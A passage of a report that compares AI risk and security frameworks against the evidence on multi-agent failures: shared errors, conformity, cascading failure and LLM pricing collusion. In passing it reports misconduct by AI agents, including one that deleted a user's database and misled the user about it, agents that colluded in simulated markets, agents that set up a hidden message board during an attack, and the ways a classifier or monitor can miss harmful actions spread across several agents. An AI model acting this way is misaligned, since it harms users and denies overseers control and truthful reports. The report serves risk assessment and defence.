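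Shared errors also matter when the agents belong to different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap doesn't measure error alone.

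Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with fixed answers. Agents with tools can look things up, which might correct some shared errors, but they might also all consult the same inaccurate page.

### Agents that give way to each other

Conformity arises when agents can see each other's answers, which they can't do in a vote. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced an early benchmark for conformity. Most later experiments follow one design, in which a model answers a question alone, learns what several other agents supposedly answered, and then answers again.

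*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested how 23 open-weight models responded when every member of a group gave the same wrong answer. The models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions where they had to recall a fact without answer options.

Giving way to the group helps when the group is right. But in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four open-weight models on seven sets of questions and found that agreement among the other agents misled models that had been right much more easily than it corrected models that had been wrong. Labelling an answer as coming from an authority also made models more likely to choose it, whether or not it was correct. This matters for systems in which a "senior" or "supervisor" agent comments on the work of others.

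Larger models conform less to other agents. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), where each model faced seven other agents, models with up to 4 billion parameters conformed 27.8% of the time and models with 27 billion or more only 7.1%. In the same experiment, one dissenting agent slightly reduced conformity among the larger models, and each additional dissenter reduced it further. Among the smallest models, one agent with the right answer made no useful difference (they conformed 29.2% of the time), and the rate fell sharply only as the dissenters approached a majority. Appointing one agent to object, a natural control for conformity, may therefore fail in systems that use small models to save money.

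These studies establish cause and effect unusually well, because the researchers changed only what the model was told about the other answers. But the researchers also wrote those answers, so the studies don't show how often real agents would be unanimously wrong. That would be rare if agents erred independently, but shared errors make it less rare. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5% of the items. The largest commercial models may be less likely to adopt a group's wrong answer than the open-weight models used in most of these experiments.

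### Collusion

Experiments on pricing by language models began with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. Two agents based on GPT-4 repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each agent could see past prices and its own results but could not message the other. Their instructions were to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level, the point at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above that level prices settled.

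A high price alone does not prove collusion, since an agent that is bad at pricing may also charge too much. Fish and colleagues therefore first checked that the model could find a profitable price when it had no competitor. They then examined the plans the agents wrote for themselves, which suggested a concern about starting a price war.

Later experiments varied the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin and colleagues had agents sell several products, and the agents tended to divide the products between them instead of competing in all of them. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues had agents act as sellers in a market where buyers and sellers both post offers. Sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other, and some models colluded more than others. The simulations by Huang and colleagues belong to the same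 line of work.

The main objection is that these markets are too simple. They have few sellers, and demand usually follows a fixed rule. Often every seller runs on the same model, and nobody new can enter and undercut the others. Real sellers face changing costs, incomplete information about rivals, and customers who go elsewhere. Any of these could break a fragile tacit agreement between two agents. The results also depend on how the instructions are worded, which supports the objection because real companies will not all write similar instructions.

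The best evidence from a real market comes from the German petrol stations, whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software. But the software was not based on language models, and the economists who studied it had to infer which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing. It is reasonable to conclude that software can learn to keep prices high in real markets, but it is still unknown whether agents based on language models do so.

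### A ranking by strength of evidence

The risks below are ordered by how well researchers have shown that each one occurs in agents based on language models, and that interaction between agents, or reliance on several of them, makes it harmful.

| Rank | Risk | Strongest support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared errors | Repeated measurements across hundreds of models and several subjects | Mostly exam-style questions |
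| 2 | Conformity | Controlled experiments by several teams | Scripted answers, and mostly smaller models |
| 3 | Cascading failure | Planted errors that researchers could follow | Little data on accidental errors |
| 4 | Miscoordination | More than 1,600 records of real runs | Older models, and a category that includes single-agent failures |
| 5 | Collusion | Repeated results in simulated markets | No confirmed case in a real market |

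Cascading failure and miscoordination rank close together, and a new count on current models could reverse their order. Emergent agency would rank below all five, since even Hammond and colleagues had no case study of it.

Larger models have conformed less in experiments so far, but more accurate models make more similar mistakes. An assessor therefore has good reason to check first how a framework covers shared errors, especially if the company relies on one agent to check another.

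The ranking does not measure how harmful each risk is. A confused handoff may delay an insurer's work by an afternoon, while collusion could raise prices for people who never chose to deal with an agent. The evidence for collusion is weak, so a framework can reasonably record it as uncertain, but omitting it would leave a gap.

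## Reading the general AI risk frameworks

General AI risk frameworks apply to any AI system, from a credit model to a chatbot. The main ones appeared between 2023 and 2025, before many companies had connected agents to each other. They still differ considerably in how they cover multi-agent risks. The EU's Code of Practice names collusion between AI systems, while the core of the NIST framework never mentions one AI system affecting another.

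### The NIST framework and its Generative AI Profile

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" deals with policies and responsibilities across an organisation. "Map" establishes what a system is for, what it consists of and whom it may affect. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers responding to the findings, including by switching a system off. The functions are divided into 72 subcategories, each a short description of a result the organisation should achieve.

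Most of this work takes an AI system as its unit of analysis. Govern applies to the whole organisation, but NIST describes the other three functions as suited to "AI system-specific contexts". The framework's user decides where the system begins and ends.

None of the 72 subcategories mentions interaction between AI systems. The text often refers to "AI actors", but NIST uses this term for the people and organisations that build, buy and use AI. It warns that when these actors are in charge of one part of a process, they may not see the other parts. The same warning would describe the insurer's two agents well.

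Some subcategories still come close to covering multi-agent risks. Map 4.2 calls for controls on a system's components, including third-party AI, and Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring those components in use. Measure 3.1 concerns "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". Here "emergent" seems to mean newly appearing, whereas multi-agent researchers use the word for group behaviour that no member shows alone.

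Measure 2.3 is probably the most useful to the insurer. It calls for performance to be demonstrated "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". The insurer tested its assessing agent on accurate summaries, but in deployment the agent receives whatever the triage agent writes, including "appears current". On a strict reading, the original test is inadequate and the insurer must repeat it with the triage agent's real output. If "similar" conditions only means similar kinds of claim, the original test is sufficient.

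The subcategories on third parties (Govern 6.1 and 6.2, Manage 3.1) help if the insurer bought one of the agents. NIST points out that a developer and the organisation using its system may measure risk differently. For example, a supplier might report how often the triage agent categorises claims correctly, when the insurer needs to know how often the agent's summaries contain statements that the policy record does not support. The subcategories fit a claimant's personal agent less well, because they concern supply chains and the insurer neither bought nor chose that agent.

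To apply the framework to a chain of agents, a user would have to define the system to include every agent that can change the outcome. Govern 1.6 already calls for an inventory of AI systems, and the user would need to add the connections between them. The user would also need to supplement Manage 2.4, which covers deactivating systems that misbehave. If the insurer switches off a faulty triage agent, the assessing agent may still have forty of that agent's summaries in its queue, so someone has to decide in advance what happens to them.

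NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement from July 2024, lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The closest in name to a multi-agent risk is "value chain and component integration". The law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarises it as the risk that opaque or third-party components may reduce accountability and allow errors along the chain. The profile also mentions "algorithmic monocultures", in which repeated use of one model leaves many decision-makers open to the same failure. This is the multi-agent risk with the best evidence, but the profile discusses it in the context of separate organisations making decisions such as hiring and lending. The nearest action it suggests is to check that training data are not too uniform. An insurer with three agents checking the same claim would still have to work out how to measure whether their errors coincide.

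NIST is revising the 2023 framework, and it has begun separate work on agents.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard from 2023, addresses risk at the level of the organisation, or whichever part of it the organisation places in scope. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, then choose controls. It must also write a "statement of applicability", which lists the chosen controls and justifies leaving out any of the 38 in the standard's annex.

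None of the 38 controls is specific to interaction between agents. The closest are the controls on third parties, under which an organisation allocates responsibilities among itself, its partners, its suppliers and its customers. This could make someone responsible for the handoff between two suppliers' agents, if somebody has noticed that it exists.

The standard allows organisations to adopt controls from elsewhere, so they can add the missing ones to the statement of applicability. The insurer could write there that every type of message between agents has a fixed form, a named owner and a yearly test. An auditor could then pick one type of message and ask to see its last test. Without such an entry, the auditor has little reason to ask. Anyone relying on a certificate should also read its scope, because a certificate that covers only the triage service doesn't show how the assessing agent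 treats the summaries.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is guidance, so organizations can't be certified against it. It adapts the general process of ISO 31000 to AI and adds a list of risk sources. The one closest to multi-agent risk is the complexity of the environment in which a system operates. This will lead users to ask what happens when another agent sends something misleading if they count other agents as part of that environment, but not if they think of it as customers, weather or road conditions.

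Both standards are voluntary, though a customer may require 42001 certification in a contract. Certification alone does not show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which relies on its own "harmonised" standards for that purpose.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses apply to an AI system, and a separate set of rules applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents. The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. Under this definition, a chain of agents can count as one system or as several.

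Unlike the NIST core, the Act refers to interaction with other systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Annex IV requires technical documentation to describe how a system interacts with other AI systems, where applicable. Article 72 requires a provider's monitoring after sale to analyse such interaction "where relevant". But none of these provisions specifies what the analysis should contain or how much resilience is enough, and a provider that considers interaction irrelevant can write very little.

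These provisions also apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. In insurance, those uses are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Water-damage claims are not on the list, so these duties, and the duty of human oversight in Article 14, would probably not apply to the insurer's two agents. That would change if the insurer used one agent to summarise applicants' medical questionnaires and another to set their health premiums.

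Even then, the insurer would have time to comply. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk obligations. They now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready.

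The delay matters for agents because, as Data Protection Report (2026) notes, those standards will set out how providers can comply. Their drafters could make "interaction with other systems" testable, for instance by requiring the pricing agent to be run on flawed summaries. If they don't, each provider will have to interpret the phrase for itself.

Which authority enforces the rules depends on who developed the system and the model inside it. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but in practice they can use these powers only once their governments have set the authorities up. According to Cooley, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises a system when the same company, or group of companies, developed both the system and its general-purpose model. Exceptions include financial institutions, where national supervisors keep the lead. One office would therefore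 usually supervise both the model and the agents when a developer sells a ready-made team of its own agents. If a company assembles agents on models from two developers, the AI Office supervises the models and a national authority supervises the combined system, and neither may have the information to explain a failure in how the agents interact.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

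Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has had powers to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, and can demand information, obtain access to models and recall models. The Commission enforces the Act rather than the Code, which it calls "a voluntary tool", and developers can show compliance in other ways.

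The Code's Safety and Security Chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. In a statement published alongside the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs said they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter covers models "and not AI systems", although developers should take into account the software that a model may foreseeably be built into.

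The chapter requires every developer that signs to treat four risks as "systemic": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also compile its own list of systemic risks, starting from broad types of harm and examining the nature and sources of each possible risk.

The wording on multiple agents is in the list of sources. The tendencies a model might have include "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" and "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems", which are the same three failures that Hammond and colleagues use as their main categories. The list also includes "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems". No other general framework considered here is as explicit about multiple agents.

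However, listing collusion as a source only requires a signatory to consider whether it could give rise to a systemic risk. If the signatory reasonably concludes that it could not, the chapter does not require a test for collusion. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Price-fixing by thousands of shopping agents might well meet the last two conditions. But the German petrol stations raised their margins with software much simpler than a language model, so a developer could argue that this kind of collusion is not specific to advanced capabilities and leave it out.

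Other failures get less coverage. The chapter's list of sources omits shared errors and conformity. The chapter uses "cascading" to describe a risk that sets off other risks or chain reactions, so an assessor who only matches words could wrongly conclude that it covers errors passed from agent to agent.

Two provisions do give developers reason to test agents together. Evaluations must match the model's expected use, with equivalent tools and scaffolding, so a developer that sells teams of agents would struggle to justify testing only a single agent. Developers must also review their frameworks at least every 12 months, taking into account how they expect their models to be used over the following year. The chapter's examples of controls include "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as specialised communication protocols and ways to identify models, but developers may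 choose other measures.

To apply the chapter to interaction between agents, a signatory would have to add its own acceptance criterion. It must define risk tiers by model capability for the four specified risks, but may use other criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. For example, it could commit to withholding a model if ten copies acting as sellers in a simulated market kept prices more than a set percentage above the competitive level. The insurer, as a customer, has no duties under the Code and can only ask its model's developer whether anyone ran such a test.

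### What developers' own frameworks measure

The companies that build the most advanced models also publish their own safety frameworks. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Broadly, each describes capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the safeguards the company intends to apply when a model approaches those capabilities. The Code reinforces this design by requiring tiers based on capabilities.

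The unit of analysis is therefore the model. Anthropic reports its Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations model by model, and treats Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. Evaluating each model separately makes sense for finding out what it could teach a would-be attacker, but works less well for harms that depend on a combination of models. In the experiment on vulnerable code that Hammond and colleagues describe, both models would have scored low in separate evaluations, which would not have shown what they could do together.

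Developers could extend the same approach to groups by repeating their capability tests with teams of agents. Suppose a lone agent completes 3 of the 20 steps in a simulated cyberattack and a team of fifty completes 14. If customers can run fifty agents, and a threshold is meant to reflect what a customer could do with the model, developers should compare the team's result with that threshold.

Anthropic's research already covers more than a framework that assesses models one at a time. In experiments on groups of Claude agents, the company found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. It warned in August 2026 that harmless quirks in individual agents "might compound into unwanted global outcomes".

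Its engineers have also had to secure large teams of agents in practice. When Zhang and colleagues had 1,000 agents reproduce the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, they gave each agent a sandbox (a closed computing environment) with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. They combined these measures because, they wrote, "no single layer of defense is sufficient to contain a team of agents."

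Each layer limits a different problem. The sandbox restricts the damage an agent can do outside the project. The classifier can stop an obviously dangerous command, but it might pass a series of commands from different agents that are individually harmless but harmful together. A later review is more likely to reveal the pattern, but only after the commands have run. If the classifier and the monitor run on models related to the agents' models, they may share some of the agents' errors, and the two layers would then give less protection than they appear to.

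The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a grader checked what they submitted. These checks were among the most important protections, though they were not safety measures in the usual sense. One agent's false step could waste another's time, but it could not become part of an accepted proof. Few businesses have a defence against cascading failure that is nearly as strong. For example, a program cannot check a claim that a policy "appears current" without consulting the policy record.

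The engineers also ran into a failure that testing one agent would not have revealed. When they ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to be stopped or restarted because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this. In an earlier version of the project, agents lost track of what the others were doing and stopped working together effectively, until the researchers moved them to a platform that recorded which pieces of the proof were ready to be worked on. Neither problem involves weapons or cyberattacks, so there is no reason for a framework built on dangerous capabilities to mention them.

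The experiment shows what a well-resourced developer does for a team of agents under its own control. It is weaker evidence about teams that customers build from the same models, because those customers have to supply the sandbox and the monitor themselves.

### Is technology-neutral wording enough?

Critics argue that the general frameworks do not mention interacting agents, and that a framework does not cover a risk it does not mention.

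The first premise is true of the NIST core and the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, but false of the AI Act and the Code. Whether the second is true depends on what "coverage" means. If a framework must name a risk to cover it, the premise is true by definition. But then it shows only that the framework doesn't name the risk, and a company following the framework might still deal with it.

Defenders reply that the frameworks are technology-neutral by design. They argue that an "AI system" can consist of one agent or several, so a duty that applies to AI systems also applies to chains of agents. An organisation that carries out this duty conscientiously will, in their view, find the risks from interaction along with the rest. They add that detailed provisions on today's agents would soon be out of date.

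The last point has some experimental support. Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent serving a group of simulated users with separate agents for each user. Groups did worse with separate agents in all four settings tested, but the remedy varied. When agents shared a budget, it helped to appoint a leader and state priorities clearly. When they shared a food order, it helped to block any agent from ordering until it had read its messages. A general framework that prescribed either remedy for everyone would often give the wrong advice. But the result also counts against the idea that conscientious users will manage by themselves, because nobody could have been sure which remedy would work without running the agents together.

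Reid and colleagues' factory example is a fair test of both positions. In it, the procurement, planning and logistics agents all act on a forecast of 105K units that should have been 10.5K.

Suppose the factory's risk team follows the NIST framework carefully and keeps a separate file on each agent. According to these files, the forecasting agent misreads about one chart in 500, which the team accepts because its human forecasters did no better. The procurement agent reliably orders what the forecast calls for, and the planning and logistics agents are just as reliable. When the forecasting agent misreads a chart, it makes an error the team has already accepted, and the other three agents behave exactly as their files describe.

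If the team keeps one file for all four agents, the costs of expected errors that Map 3.2 calls for change. The cost of a misread chart now includes a warehouse of unwanted materials, the overtime and the trucks. With one forecast each working day, an error rate of one in 500 means a misreading about every two years. The team may well decide that this is too often and hold any order above three times the yearly average until a person approves it. This would stop the order for 105K units, which is ten times the usual volume. A misreading of 10.5K as 15K would still get through but do much less damage.

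Both teams followed the framework. The defenders are therefore right that its wording can cover a cascading failure, but following it does not guarantee that an assessment will include one. The result depended on where each team drew the boundary, which the framework lets users decide.

The other frameworks fare differently in the same case, partly because some of them do not apply to the factory at all.

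| Framework | Does it apply to the factory? | What it offers against the error | What the factory would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | If the factory adopts it | Costing of errors, monitoring of components | A boundary around all four agents, and a limit on orders |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | If the factory adopts it and the agents are in scope | A documented risk assessment, with someone responsible for it | An entry for each handoff, with a test |
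| AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably not, since ordering stock is not a listed use | Nothing | All of its own controls |
| Code of Practice | No, only to the model's developer | Interaction as a possible source of systemic risk | All of its own controls |
| Developers' frameworks | No, only to the developer | Tests for dangerous capabilities | All of its own controls |

The AI Act shows that technology-neutral rules do not necessarily apply everywhere, which weakens the defence for a reason that has little to do with agents. Its high-risk rules may be technology-neutral, but they apply only to certain uses. However broadly one reads "AI system", they will not cover a chain of agents that orders a factory's stock. That may be sensible, because the factory mostly harms itself.

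Naming agents in the text, as the critics proposed, would not have been enough either. If Map 4.2 had referred to "components, including other agents", the team with four files might have noted that the procurement agent receives forecasts from another agent and done nothing more. An instruction to put a tenfold error into each part's output, and to record how far it spreads before something stops it, would have been much harder to satisfy with four separate files. The notice that Xie and colleagues planted was a test of this kind. Such an instruction would apply equally well to a chain of spreadsheets, so a framework can be specific about what to test without mentioning agents or any other technology.

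## Reading the security frameworks

Security frameworks cover agents in much more detail than the general AI risk frameworks do. Several have entries on messages between agents, delegation and errors that spread. But nearly all of them describe what an attacker could do to a system, and the multi-agent risks with the best evidence can arise without an attacker.

### How a threat catalogue works

An entry in a threat catalogue names and describes a threat, gives at least one example, and lists mitigations, or controls against it. *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, OWASP's list of 17 threats, is typical. Its entry T12, "Agent Communication Poisoning", describes attackers who manipulate the channels between agents to spread false information. In one example, an attacker forges messages so that several agents seem to agree. The mitigations include cryptographic authentication, which lets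 an agent verify who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it.

To use this entry, the insurer's security team would find every point where one agent receives a message from another. At each one, it would ask whether an outsider could insert or change a message, and whether the insurer already has the mitigations. Ordinary threat modelling works much the same way. A post from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes it as dividing a system into components, identifying the trust boundaries between them, and checking each boundary against a set of threat types. These are usually the six in STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An attacker could do several of these things to the triage agent's summaries, but none of the six applies when the triage agent itself writes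 "appears current" without checking the policy record.

### OWASP's threat list and multi-agent guide

OWASP organises its list around six questions about a system, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory. The last question is whether several agents interact. If they do, OWASP points the team to three threats: agent communication poisoning (T12), rogue agents (T13) and human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14). Rogue agents are malicious or compromised agents that evade monitoring and may pass harmful instructions to others. In human attacks, people exploit delegation between agents. For example, an attacker might send a request back and forth between two agents until the system assumes it has already been approved and grants it. Elsewhere in the list, T16 covers abuse of the protocols that agents use to communicate with each other and with their tools, and T5 covers the spread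 of false information.

In its playbook for T12 to T14, OWASP recommends encrypting and authenticating messages, limiting which agents can communicate, and giving each agent a quota. Several agents should agree before the system takes a high-risk action. The system should isolate any agent that behaves suspiciously and revoke its privileges. Teams should also look for actions that one agent refuses and another later approves. Engineers could build and test most of these controls, which is rarely true of what the general frameworks recommend.

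OWASP oddly presents T5 as an attack, although the failure can happen without an attacker. In its introduction, OWASP describes an accidental case, in which an agent mistakes an unusual financial transaction for a legitimate one and other agents validate the mistake and act on it. Yet the entry's title is "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", and an attacker plants the false information in all four of its examples. A team that builds its tests from these examples will cover planted falsehoods but may miss accidental errors. The main mitigation, a second check on AI-generated information before anyone uses it in a critical decision, would help with both.

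OWASP includes some failures that don't involve an attacker. Its T7 entry covers agents that pursue their goals in harmful ways "without direct malicious input", such as a trading agent that breaks the rules to meet a profit target. But a single agent can do this alone, so the entry adds little about how agents interact.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the threat list to whole systems of agents. Its case studies are useful as templates but don't show how often these threats occur. *10 - Case Studies*, a page from a community playbook based on the guide, describes them as plausible scenarios, not accounts of real incidents. The first case study is about a single agent that processes expense claims.

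### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

The Top 10 is shorter and better known. OWASP (2025) published it in December 2025 with help from more than 100 contributors. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, defines each of the entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, and gives an example. ASI03 covers agents that inherit more authority than they should, including through delegation, but three other entries deal most directly with groups of agents.

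ASI07, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", covers agents that exchange plans and results without checking who sent a message or whether it was changed on the way. In the example, an attacker registers a fake agent with a description copied from a real one, and other agents send it instructions meant for the real agent. The security company Aikido lists three remedies: mutual authentication, signed messages and protection against replay, in which an attacker resends an old but genuine message. These would stop an attacker from posing as the insurer's triage agent, but they don't address the risk of a vague summary from the real agent.

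However, the definition of ASI07 also mentions a lack of "semantic validation", which means checking the content of a message as well as its sender. The fixed form for claims could count as semantic validation, especially if the assessing agent rejects forms with empty fields. An insurer that reads the definition generously could therefore use ASI07 to justify the form, although nothing in the example suggests using one.

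ASI08, "Cascading Failures", is the entry that most clearly covers accidents. Its definition begins with "a single fault or malicious event", and Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson, explains that the entry covers how a fault spreads, whatever its source. A decision based on a hallucination counts as much as a malicious prompt. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert and shut down parts of the network, so the company causes its own outage. The factory that ordered ten times too much material failed in the same way.

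PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* lists controls for ASI08 that include barriers between agents, credentials that expire quickly, logs that reveal tampering, and a circuit breaker between the agent that plans and the agent that acts. A circuit breaker stops the flow of work when some measurement passes a limit. In the security example, it could require a person's approval once the agents have disconnected three servers within a minute. It would work whether the alert was a mistake or a trick, but only if someone chose the right measurement. A circuit breaker that counts failed requests would not have helped the factory, because all its wrong orders went through successfully.

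ASI10, "Rogue Agents", covers compromised or malicious agents that depart from their purpose, collude, copy themselves or take over a workflow. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that the entry concerns how an agent behaves after it has gone wrong, regardless of any intrusion that may have caused it. Snyk's *Rogue agents* points out that each action may look reasonable by itself. Rules that check actions one at a time can therefore miss the pattern. Sotiropoulos recommends monitoring agents for drift, unexpected use of tools and new communication partners.

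The example for ASI10 is an incident at Replit, a coding platform. An agent invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a user's production database and then gave misleading answers about what it had done. The incident was serious and involved no attacker, but it was the failure of a single agent. The entry also mentions collusion, but only by compromised or malicious agents, so it does not cover two shops' pricing agents that stop undercutting each other. An assessor who searched the Top 10 for the word "collude" could wrongly conclude that it addresses this risk.

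When it launched the list, OWASP (2025) wrote that "these are not theoretical risks". It linked poisoned memory to a known attack on Google's Gemini, and rogue agents to the Replit incident. It gave the least specific support for the two entries that depend most on interaction between agents. It stated that forged messages had misdirected whole clusters of agents and that false signals had cascaded through automated pipelines, but it did not name an incident for either.

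OWASP's *Resources Library* describes a crosswalk that maps 51 vulnerabilities from four OWASP lists to controls in other frameworks. This could save the insurer a lot of searching, but only for risks that are on at least one of those lists.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of cyberattacks, ATLAS is organized into tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and techniques, which are their ways of achieving them. MITRE added techniques for attacks on AI agents in 2025 and 2026. But an attack on an agent's memory or tools may involve only one agent, so an assessor should check whether each new technique depends on a second agent before counting it as multi-agent coverage.

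In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) criticise ATLAS for gaps in its coverage of agent coordination, and for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. MITRE has added to ATLAS since they made these criticisms in December 2025, and the additions may have filled some of the coordination gaps. They also object that ATLAS does not prescribe controls. ATLAS lists mitigations for its techniques, so this is fair only in the sense that each organisation decides which ones to adopt.

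The criticism about documented attacks is the most important for multi-agent systems. A record of a real attack is good evidence that the threat exists, but it is only available after the attack. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how the company's own agents had coordinated during a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, one agent used file names inside a compromised system to set up a hidden message board for the others, and agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. No one could have learned about this beforehand from a catalogue of past attacks. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues instead try to describe threats that connections between agents make possible but that few people have observed. This can provide earlier warning,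 but it also means including threats that may never materialise.

Companies can narrow the gap through red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Microsoft (2026) updated its list of agent failures after a year of red teaming. The additions include abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools, and agents that reveal their inner workings to someone probing for weaknesses. Because testers are looking for ways to cause harm, they are less likely to find an accidental misunderstanding between two agents.

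### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) is a method for finding threats in a particular system. Huang (2025) introduced it through the Cloud Security Alliance in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. A team divides its system into seven layers and looks for threats in each. The table applies the method to the insurer's two agents and adds a column for accidents.

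| Layer | What it contains at the insurer | What an attacker might do | What could go wrong by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model behind both agents | Write text that misleads the model | Both agents misunderstand the same policy clause |
| 2. Data operations | Customers' emails and the policy records | Change a policy record | A policy record is out of date |
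| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs each agent and passes on the summary | Exploit a flaw in the software | The software cuts off a long summary |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | Servers and logins | Steal the triage agent's login | A restart sends the same claim twice |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs | Erase the evidence | The logs keep the summary but not the email |
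| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and payment limits | Find a way around a limit | A rule keeps the assessing agent from seeing the policy record |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The handoff, the human reviewer and any claimant's agent | Pose as a claimant's agent | The assessing agent treats "appears current" as confirmed |

The method is most useful for threats that cross layers, and *00 - Overview*, from the same community playbook, gives addressing such threats as one of the method's purposes. Suppose a policy record is out of date (layer 2). The triage agent describes the policy as current, the assessing agent accepts this (layer 7), and the logs do not show where the statement came from (layer 5). None of these problems is very serious alone, but together they lead to a wrong payment that nobody can explain. The team could require the summary to include a link to the policy record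 and the date of its last update.

The last column shows that the seven layers apply to accidents as well as attacks. But a team following a threat-modelling method would normally fill in only the attacker's column. MAESTRO's coverage of miscoordination therefore depends on whether someone also asks what could go wrong without an attacker.

Guides to MAESTRO also differ on the sixth layer. The consultancy Elevate Consult calls it security and compliance, as in the table, but Kumar, in *MAESTRO*, calls it orchestration, or coordination of the agents. The handoff clearly fits in Kumar's orchestration layer, but in Elevate Consult's version it could belong to the agent frameworks or to the ecosystem. If different people are responsible for those two layers, each may leave it to the other. The Cloud Security Alliance has also used MAESTRO to examine A2A, a protocol for communication between agents.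 The exchange between agents is hard to overlook there because it is the subject of the analysis.

### Cisco's framework

Chang and colleagues made their criticism of ATLAS while introducing a catalogue for Cisco. The catalogue lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques for achieving them, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content. Chang and colleagues call it "the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date". In a comparison of frameworks, they give it a "yes" for "multi-agent/tools", OWASP a "partial" and ATLAS a "no".

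That "yes" is weak evidence of multi-agent coverage. Chang and colleagues rated their own work, and their category combines multi-agent systems with tool use, which a single agent is also capable of. Several subtechniques do involve more than one agent, such as posing as a trusted agent, introducing a rogue one, getting agents to defeat a model's safeguards together, and gaining permissions through delegation. The report's abstract lists "multi-agent collusion" as a risk, but none of the 112 subtechniques has that name, and none covers cascading failure or miscoordination.

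The content categories apply whether or not an attacker is involved. One of them, hallucinations and misinformation, would cover the factory's misread chart but not the actions of the three agents that used the wrong number, because it describes a bad output and not what other agents do with it.

Cisco's first release also had few controls. Chang and colleagues wrote that it did not yet map its objectives comprehensively to controls, and that they planned to add a separate list of threats to agents. An assessor should therefore use the current online version. Entries should be cited by name rather than by code, because the original report uses AITech-1.3 for "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the main text and for "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix.

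### Why an attacker model leaves these gaps

The next table compares the OWASP and Cisco lists with the five risks ranked earlier by strength of evidence, starting with the strongest.

| Risk | OWASP threat list | OWASP Top 10 | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Conformity | Only if an attacker forges a consensus | No entry | No entry |
| Cascading failure | T5, with an attacker in every example | ASI08, whatever the cause | No entry |
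| Miscoordination | No entry | At most, "semantic validation" in ASI07 | No entry |
| Collusion | No entry | ASI10, but only by compromised or malicious agents | In the abstract only |

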